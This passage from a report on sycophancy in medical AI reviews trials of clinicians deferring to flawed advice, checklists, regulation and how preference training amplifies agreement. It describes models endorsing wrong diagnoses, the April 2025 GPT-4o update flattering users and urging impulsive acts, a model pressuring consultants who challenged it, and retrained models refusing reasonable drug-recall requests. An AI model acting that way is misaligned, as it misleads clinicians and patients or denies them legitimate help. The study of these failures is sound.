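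These results are less encouraging than those of Buçinca and colleagues, whose forced steps helped members of the public resist wrong suggestions about food. The difference may come from how easily people could check the answer. A participant unsure about a murmur could only replay the recording, and on average these participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling.

The AI made errors on a preset schedule, and their effect on participants was nearly the opposite of sycophancy's. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so it disputed every correct first verdict and agreed with every incorrect one. The disputes caused the harm. A sycophantic AI would have agreed with the correct verdicts too, and participants would probably have become more confident instead of less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that private commitment may not give people the resolve to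 overrule an AI. It is much weaker evidence about the other use of private commitment, keeping the user's opinion out of the prompt, because that takes no resolve.

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that physicians can't be the only safeguard. They argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction because they can track an AI's results over many patients. Ordinary accuracy monitoring could still miss sycophancy, so a hospital would also need something like the two-round audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

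### Warnings from other models

The clearest success so far came from telling physicians which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial in Pakistan, in which 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors, and the physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

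The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. If the two Pakistani trials are comparable, the cues made up for roughly half of the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in the first trial, though the trials used different models and different physicians. The score covers all six cases, so it already accounts for any good advice that the cues led physicians to reject.

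Other models did most of the error detection. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green meant all three ratings were 100 per cent. The physicians still had to act on a red light, but they didn't have to find the suspicious recommendation themselves, as they would with a checklist or a time-out. All the treated physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial can't separate their effects. The accuracy figure alone would be very easy to display.

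The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to catch. When a researcher changes myasthenia gravis to ALS, the result is a mistake that a capable model would seldom make and that other capable models are likely to flag. With a real mistake, all three models may be confident about the same wrong diagnosis if they learned from similar texts, and the light would then turn green. The panel that rated ChatGPT-5.1's advice also included GPT-5.1, so it was less independent than three outside models would have been.

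Warnings would be less informative in ordinary use than they were in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong and physicians therefore had good reason to heed a red light. With an adviser that is wrong in one case in ten, the same lights would give many more false alarms for each error they caught. Physicians would also see these lights all day and could come to ignore them.

The researchers generated all the recommendations in advance and allowed no conversation with the model, partly so that skill at writing prompts would not affect the results. This also prevented physicians from influencing the advice. The same method could be adapted to counter sycophancy. If the physician with the swollen-leg patient has persuaded the main model to agree on cellulitis, a panel of models could review only the history and the proposed diagnosis, without the physician's arguments. But naming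 a diagnosis may be enough to make the panel approve it. Asking each model for its own diagnosis and comparing the answers afterwards would avoid that.

### Trust in an AI that agrees

Physicians in these trials often deferred to an AI that was wrong, but participants in another experiment favoured an AI that agreed with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental health professionals and psychology students to assess written cases, then showed them a mock AI's recommendations on diagnosis and triage (how urgently someone needs care, and what kind). Participants trusted the recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

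Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias and find it somewhat reassuring, since professionals who stick to their own judgment might correct a faulty AI. It would be much less reassuring with a sycophantic model, which would seldom disagree with them.

Some of the behavior they found is sensible, whatever it is called. Agreement from an independent adviser is evidence that both are right. Someone who is very good at diagnosis also has more reason to doubt an AI that disagrees, though people who claim expertise may not have it. It would be a mistake to give the same weight to agreement from a model that has already seen the user's answer. The experiment can't show whether professionals make this distinction, because the mock AI did not adapt to its users and any agreement with it was a coincidence. The members of the public who called a flattering AI "objective" apparently did not make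 the distinction.

The psychologists stuck to their own view, which seems to conflict with the heart-sound experiment, where people gave up correct verdicts. Initial confidence may explain the difference. Participants who heard an ambiguous murmur, and had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, had little reason to insist on their own verdict. A psychologist who has settled on a diagnosis from a detailed case may have more. If so, an AI's errors would do the most harm to people who are unsure. Its agreement would do the most harm to confident people, and a forced step that asks only whether they are sure would not help them, because they would say yes.

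The experiment did not test a remedy, but it suggests that privately recording a diagnosis might make clinicians more attached to it, and so quicker to dismiss a conflicting answer from an independent model. This effect did not appear in the heart-sound experiment, where participants who judged first were, if anything, more easily swayed. Whether it occurs with diagnoses that people care about more is unknown.

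### What students can do afterwards

Measuring accuracy while people use AI can't show whether they still reason well without it. Fan and colleagues studied this in a 2026 preprint that Bihorac describes. They randomly assigned 496 fourth-year medical students in China to different kinds of help with difficult cases, and analysed results from 389. Some students used an AI that gave answers on request, some used one that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and some had no AI.

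A week after the tools were withdrawn, every student diagnosed one difficult case alone. Of those who had started with an AI that asked questions but gave no answers, 24.6 per cent got it right, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who had been able to ask for answers from the start and 9 per cent of those who had worked without AI.

The unaided students' low score is the most surprising result. If AI answers simply stopped people from thinking, the students who did all the thinking themselves should have learned the most. Bihorac interprets this to mean that a well-timed question gives learners something to try when they are stuck. That interpretation also fits the trials of reflection without AI, in which students gained little from being told to think again.

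However, a single case is weak evidence for ranking three ways of teaching. The results might have been different for a disease that the questions prepared students for less well. About a fifth of the students are also missing from the analysis. Even in the best group, three quarters got the diagnosis wrong.

The experiment bears only indirectly on sycophancy, because it did not plant errors in the AI's answers or measure whether those answers followed the students' opinions. Its questioning AI is still an unusual remedy, because a change in the software prompts the user to make the extra effort. An AI that gives no diagnosis can't present the student's own diagnosis as a second opinion, but it could still be sycophantic in its choice of questions. If a student suspects cellulitis, for example, and the AI asks only about redness and warmth, the student will end up defending that diagnosis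 more thoroughly. The student would have a reason to think of a clot if the AI asked what else could make a single leg swell.

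## Forced steps in working practice

Hospital staff often skip required steps, rush them, or record them as done without doing them. This has happened in some form with surgical checklists, drug alerts and an AI stethoscope, though training and support may reduce it. There is little evidence on forced steps outside medicine. Even a step that everyone performs properly takes time, and the time spent per mistake caught depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

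### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a forced step that hospitals around the world have adopted. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity and allergies, and others make the team talk about what could go wrong. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and the rate of deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

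Ontario provided a much larger test, because the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after they introduced checklists, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval is consistent with a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the halving that the 2009 study found.

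*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a debate in the *BMJ* about why these results differ. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the original study, argue that Ontario imposed the checklist too quickly and that the analysis included many minor outpatient operations, which rarely cause death. The second point explains little, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a relative drop of about 8 per cent that was also not significant.

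The better evidence for surgical checklists comes from places that gave hospitals more help. Surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 39 per cent during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no similar fall among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, with no such fall at other hospitals in the state.

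David Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that this is selection bias. South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme probably differ from those that don't. They make the same objection to a Dutch study in which patients with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying. An emergency that leaves no time for a checklist, for example, is also more likely to kill the patient. Haynes and Gawande partly concede this, accepting that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well.

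### What a completed form can hide

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health found this hard to believe, according to *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist. Later observation supports his doubt.

For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large teaching hospital that reported to Ontario's health ministry. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began, including the one for the discussion at the end, which rarely took place. One reason was that they might have to correct an empty box as an error weeks later, when nobody remembered the case. They could tick "no", but many didn't regard that as a real option, and some were reluctant to challenge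 a surgeon who had skipped a step.

This evidence comes from one hospital, several years after the period Urbach and colleagues studied. But *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports similar accounts from nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists interviewed in eight provinces in 2011. Most of the 51 people interviewed said that teams went through the checklist incompletely or inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete anyway. Few of the doctors invited agreed to talk, so those who did may have had unusually strong views.

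Video gives a more exact measure. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records. The records showed 89 per cent of checklist items as done, but on video the teams covered 47 per cent. Teams paused before the first cut in every operation, but the pause typically lasted about 42 seconds, and they covered fewer than half of its items. The video figures may slightly understate what teams checked, because an item counted only if someone said it aloud, and a nurse can check an allergy silently.

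Poor use could therefore explain much of the gap between the 2009 study and Ontario. If the checklist cuts deaths by 46 per cent when teams use it properly, and the benefit is proportional to proper use, Ontario's 8.5 per cent drop would mean that teams used it properly in a little under one operation in five. However, the drop would also fit a checklist that does very little even when teams use it well. The Scottish and South Carolina results support the first explanation, but only for a checklist that comes with training and coaching. A hospital that only adds a forced step to its AI software should therefore expect a result closer to Ontario's.

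Unlike a ticked box, a private commitment could help a hospital see whether physicians are completing the step carelessly. If a physician records "cellulitis" before opening the AI, the hospital can later compare that answer with the final diagnosis.

### Drug alerts

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings, for instance that two drugs may interact dangerously. The doctor must change the prescription or override the alert. When so many alerts appear that people dismiss them without much thought, the problem is usually called *alert fatigue*.

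Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 studies and puts the rate at 90 per cent, even though some hospitals had already cut the number of alerts considerably. A later meta-analysis by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimates 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

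A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who overrides nine in ten may be making no mistakes. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, researchers judged anywhere from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent of overrides inappropriate, a range too wide to be much use. Ray and Wilson (2026) point out that researchers lack clear criteria for when alert fatigue is present. Overriding can still become a dangerous habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss the true ones as well.

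Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed. They found no significant reduction in the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or some harm.

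A forced pause before every AI answer would be less informative than these drug interaction alerts, because each alert is triggered by a particular pair of drugs, while the pause would occur whether or not anything was wrong.

### A stethoscope that added steps

Clinicians can also abandon an optional step. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial that randomly assigned 96 family doctors' practices to receive an AI stethoscope and 109 to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and AI then checks the recording for signs of heart failure and two other conditions. After 12 months, the two groups had diagnosed heart failure at about the same rate (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

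The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about one per user per month. These covered at most 2 per cent of the patients registered with those practices, so the device could hardly have changed the overall rate unless doctors had used it on most of the people at risk. By the end of the year, 70 per cent of the practices had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker told Imperial College London that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and didn't work well with their record systems, as Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

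Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure. The device may have partly caused this difference, but doctors presumably chose it for patients they already suspected of having heart problems. The comparison between whole practices avoids that problem, so it is a better guide to what a hospital would gain by handing out a similar tool.

The stethoscope gave doctors new information about the patient, yet many still didn't find the extra steps worthwhile. A time-out gives them no new information unless they look for it, so an optional one would probably fare worse. If it is compulsory, people can't openly drop it, but they may complete it the way the Ontario nurses completed their forms.

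### Consultants, lawyers and programmers

Management consultants have provided some of the few observations of professionals challenging a language model's work. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a model to help them recommend business decisions. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. When they challenged its analysis, the model tended to argue harder instead of reconsidering, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. It also buried them in data and analysis they hadn't requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*

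This looks like the opposite of sycophancy, since the model defended its answer, as the reasoning variants of GPT-5 mostly did in the tests on clinical cases. The study is evidence against checking a model's work by arguing with it. Hila Lifshitz, one of Randazzo's co-authors, went further and told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That seems too strong, because a consultant who doubts a revenue figure can recalculate it in a spreadsheet without asking the model.

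The best-known legal example of this is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023 in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Searching for the case in a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes. But this is an anecdote, and such cases come to light only when somebody catches the mistake, so they can't show how often lawyers check or how well checking works. There also seems to be no published field test of forced checking with a language model among judges, auditors or financial advisers.

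In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of their AI use at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The data are self-reported and can't establish causation. Still, the survey suggests that the users who trust a model most would be least inclined to check it. That is a problem for voluntary checks, because flattery raises users' trust in a model.

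Users often give no sign that they have noticed an AI's mistake. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 63 per cent as involving some failure, and in 79 per cent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common type of failure, the AI confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

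A user who spots an error and closes the window leaves no sign of having noticed it, so the 79 per cent does not measure how many mistakes users missed. In most of these conversations the user wrote only one message. Among longer conversations, where users had a chance to object, the figure drops to about 50 per cent.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. They add that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but this means little because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't have complained about them.

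Software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are often experts and can verify the result. When code doesn't run, the programmer can see that something is wrong, regardless of their own opinion or a sycophantic model's reassurance. Few other professions get such quick feedback.

There is also little basis for applying one profession's working method in another. *Who Does What?*, which draws on 113 papers about decisions made with language models, notes that many proposals for the model's role never compare that role with alternatives.

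### The cost of a two-minute check

If a physician consults an AI about 30 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each answer, the checking takes an hour. With 15-minute appointments, the physician sees four fewer patients or goes home an hour later.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the check prevents. Let t be the time per check, p the share of consultations in which the AI's advice is wrong and the physician would otherwise follow it, and c the share of those errors that the check catches. The average time spent per error caught is then

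t / (p × c)

The table gives the result for a two-minute check.

| Share of consultations with a harmful error to catch | Check catches 50% | Check catches 10% | Check catches 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 min | 1 h 40 min | 4 h 10 min |
| 10% | 40 min | 3 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
| 5% | 1 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |
| 1% | 6 h 40 min | 33 h 20 min | 83 h 20 min |

The first column of results is optimistic and roughly matches what forced steps recovered in the meal experiment. The last column is closer to the trials without AI. In those trials, an average benefit would mean one extra correct diagnosis in about 33 patients, on cases that people got wrong about 69 per cent of the time. The tool would therefore correct about 4 per cent of errors, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

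Sycophantic errors probably belong toward the right of the table, because the physician already believes the wrong answer and the AI has just confirmed it. A hospital moves down the table as its AI improves. Rarer mistakes take longer to find, and physicians who check hundreds of good answers in a row will start to hurry, which also lowers c.

Spending an hour and twenty minutes to prevent one error is much easier to justify when the error would have been missing a fatal clot than when it would have been prescribing the wrong cream for a rash. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which lead to more scans and appointments.

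Checking fewer cases would save time. If a fifth of consultations contain half of the errors, checking only those takes 12 minutes a day instead of 60 and still catches half as many errors, so each error caught takes 60 per cent less time. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a similar approach, with compulsory pauses only for high-risk decisions. They would judge risk by how severe and irreversible the harm could be, how uncertain the AI's answer is or how far it conflicts with the clinician's view, and whether bias against some groups of patients is likely. Severity is a better trigger than conflict for catching sycophancy because it can prompt a check even when the physician and the model agree, as would a rule that every patient with one swollen leg gets a second look.

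Some protections against sycophancy take almost no time. For example, a physician can keep a diagnosis out of the prompt by typing it in a different box.

### Who has to do the checking

The law tends to rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

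This scheme doesn't handle sycophancy well. The power to override an AI protects a patient only if somebody sees a reason to use it, and a physician sees none when the model agrees. The rule does require developers to do more than add a warning label, and keeping users' opinions from the model could be one way to make oversight effective. But a general chatbot that a doctor opens on a phone may not count as a high-risk system.

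The US Food and Drug Administration, which revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, also relies on the clinician's review. Under US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A sycophantic answer could easily appear to meet this condition, because every fact it gives in support of cellulitis can be true while it leaves out the surgery.

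The American Medical Association similarly prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgment without displacing it, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports. The article also says that a physician's supervision may sometimes make an accurate AI less accurate. This could happen if a physician discloses a wrong diagnosis to a sycophantic model and so biases the answer they then review.

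The physician is the most obvious person for a patient to sue. Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have, and following a chatbot is unlikely to be much of a defence. In the *Mata* case, the lawyers paid the fine, not the company that made ChatGPT. Liability gives professionals a strong reason to check a model's answer, but it doesn't give them the time to do so or a way to see how the model would have answered if they hadn't shared their opinion.

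Pan and colleagues argue that responsibility should follow control. They would hold physicians responsible for their judgment in the individual case, hospitals for testing the AI locally, fitting it into the work and monitoring it, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. That division seems sensible for sycophancy. Only the physician can go back and ask about the surgery. The hospital decides whether its software sends the physician's diagnosis to the model, and the developer decides how the model is trained to respond to it.

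Brode's review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Bihorac cites, also divides the work between clinicians, who should assess first, and developers, who should build in the opportunity to do so. But experience with surgical checklists suggests that building in the step won't be enough. Someone at the hospital would also need to read some of the assessments its physicians write.

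## Training against sycophancy

Preference training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in the model, and further training can weaken that tendency. In tests on small models, the reduction has ranged from modest to almost complete, and it was largest on the narrowest tasks. Some of the retrained models also refused reasonable requests or followed instructions less well. None of these experiments involved clinicians making decisions about patients, so we can only infer how well the results apply to AI second opinions.

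### From a slight preference to a habit

Preference training starts with raters comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts what people would choose. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the language model learns to agree more often.

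Suppose a physician writes that the swollen leg looks like cellulitis, and the model has only two possible answers. Answer *a* agrees, and answer *c* suggests a clot. If r(a) and r(c) are their scores, the usual reward model assumes that

chance that a rater prefers a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c))))

If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, r(a) − r(c) comes to about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what an idealised form of training does with such a gap. In this two-answer case, it multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

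e^(β(r(a) − r(c)))

where β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. With 60 per cent of raters favouring agreement, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power of β. The table shows the result for a model that agreed with the wrong diagnosis 20 per cent of the time before training.

| Strength of training (β) | Model agrees, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Model agrees, if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
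| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The same procedure can therefore create sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether the raters fall above or below 50 per cent. The starting point also matters. A model that initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach 7 per cent at β = 5, instead of 65 per cent. Training should thus add the most sycophancy where the model was initially unsure, and those are probably the cases where a clinician wants a second opinion.

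Strong preferences weigh more than mild ones, so counting how many raters prefer agreement isn't quite enough. If raters slightly favour agreement in nine comparisons out of ten (55 to 45) but strongly favour correction in the tenth (99 to 1), the average score favours correction. A panel of physicians who reacted strongly to a missed clot could in principle outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, at least while training optimises only weakly for the score.

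Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and compared the average scores. Agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy rose as they sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one. It fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

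### Do raters prefer agreement?

Early evidence that raters reward agreement with the user comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

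The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

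As reinforcement learning against that reward model continued, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' favourite texts and repeated more of the users' mistakes. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a related model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think earlier stages of training contribute too.

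A newer analysis from Meta gives reason to doubt how much raters are to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three sets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set designed to capture diverse values in five countries. Much of that preference was for answers that agreed with users' valid claims.

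They conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. It does, but even a small preference can do damage. Leaving out ties, raters in the first two sets chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent in the worked example. Whether that produces sycophancy depends on whether the reward model learns to reward all agreement or only agreement with users who are right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who the raters are and how developers question them seem to matter at least as much as any general human preference for agreement.

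Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to judge responses, which can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent when the instructions rewarded the opposite quality. The gap was under half a percentage point after ten training steps and was still growing at 1,000. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas 20 random qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The result is therefore better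 evidence that careless instructions can increase sycophancy than of how much they do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

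OpenAI attributed the change to its use of short-term feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the new reward based on these clicks weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias toward agreement is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe any mistake in the prompt. Users who click the buttons are rating answers to their own prompts. The episode isn't a clean test, though, because OpenAI also adjusted the model's default personality in the same update.

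OpenAI's checks failed to catch the problem before release. The company reports that its offline tests looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. It has since said it is adding such tests. Comparing user satisfaction was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people in the experiments on personal conflicts also preferred the AI that took their side.

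OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would revise its training to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people eventually discover that the flattery harmed them, but it would help less in the case of the swollen leg if the physician never hears about the clot.

### Two names for one drug

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest medical test of retraining. It asked five models to write a persuasive note saying that one drug had new side effects and that people should take another one instead. Both names referred to the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models had already matched such names almost perfectly in an earlier test, so any model that wrote the note was making a false claim it could have identified as false.

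GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the note for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47 and Llama 3 70B for 29. Chen and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt: permission to refuse, and an instruction to recall information about the drugs before answering.

| | Refused, original prompt | Refused, both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o (each) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
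| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |

With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the right reason for refusing in each of those cases. Permission to refuse by itself made them decline over 60 per cent of the requests, but it had little effect on the Llama models. Llama 3 8B responded differently from the others, with refusals that gave no correct reason rising from 2 to 66 per cent of its answers. It had apparently learned to refuse without identifying the reason. The researchers point out that a hint about drug names helps only someone who already suspects that drug names are the problem.

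The researchers also retrained the two smallest models. They collected 300 good refusals that larger models had produced with both additions in the prompt, then trained the small models to give those answers without the additions. Training Llama took under an hour and less than $10 of computing. On 100 requests about cancer drugs outside the training examples, refusals by GPT-4o mini rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the right reason in 79. Refusals by Llama 3 8B rose from 30 to 99, with the right reason in 70. The models also improved on requests about singers, writers with pen names and places with two names.

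The retrained models did about as well as before on ten tests of general and medical knowledge, including the three steps of the US medical licensing examination. Chen and colleagues also checked 20 reasonable requests, such as notes about genuine drug recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The researchers regard this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals. I think so many refusals are a considerable drawback. A hospital pharmacist who needed to warn patients about a recalled drug would not be happy with a tool that declined two in five reasonable requests, as Llama did. None of the ten knowledge tests would have revealed this problem.

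The likely cause is that all 300 training examples showed a model refusing, so none rewarded the model for distinguishing a false premise from a true one. The test is also easier than diagnosis in one respect, because no uncertainty remains once the model has matched the two names. For the swollen leg, the model may put the probability of a clot at only 60 per cent, and a policy of refusing illogical requests does not settle how it should respond.

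### Opinions that carry no information

A better set of examples includes users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Developers take questions with known answers, attach a randomly chosen user opinion to each, and train the model to give the true answer. If half of the opinions are correct and each question has two possible answers, a model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user gets only about half right, so it can do well only by answering the question itself.

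Wei and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2023 with simple templates, using only facts that the model already got right when asked neutrally. Without that filter, the training would also teach the model to disregard users on questions it can't answer correctly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a refinement of the idea for a related fault, in which a model states falsehoods under pressure. The training examples come in pairs that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it can't succeed by objecting to everything.

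Training on random opinions also has a drawback, because it teaches the model to treat a physician's opinion as noise when it is evidence. The loss is small when the model is used for a second opinion, because the physician can still combine their own view with the model's. This is easier when the model's answer doesn't already include the physician's view. The loss would matter more for software that acts on its own answer.

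### The same answer with and without the opinion

*Consistency training* needs no answer key. Developers ask the model a neutral question and save its answer. They then add a user's opinion to the question and train the model to give the saved answer anyway. In symbols, if x is the case, u the user's opinion and y the model's answer to x alone, the training minimises

−log P(y | x, u)

which is small when the model is likely to give the same answer after seeing the opinion.

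Irpan and colleagues tried this in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. According to a research proposal that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reprint, the share of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62 per cent, and its general knowledge was essentially unchanged. Training on saved answers that did not come from the current model damaged its abilities.

The method suits medicine in that it directly targets content steering. Developers could use it on cases where experts disagree about the diagnosis.

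But the method preserves whatever the neutral answer was. If the model misses a clot when given only the findings, training makes it more likely to keep missing the clot when a physician suggests one. Africa and Mani, whom Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite, found that consistency training can entrench bad tendencies a model already has. The added text must also contain only opinion, because a model trained to ignore facts like "she had surgery last week" would be worse than a sycophantic one.

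### Changing the reward

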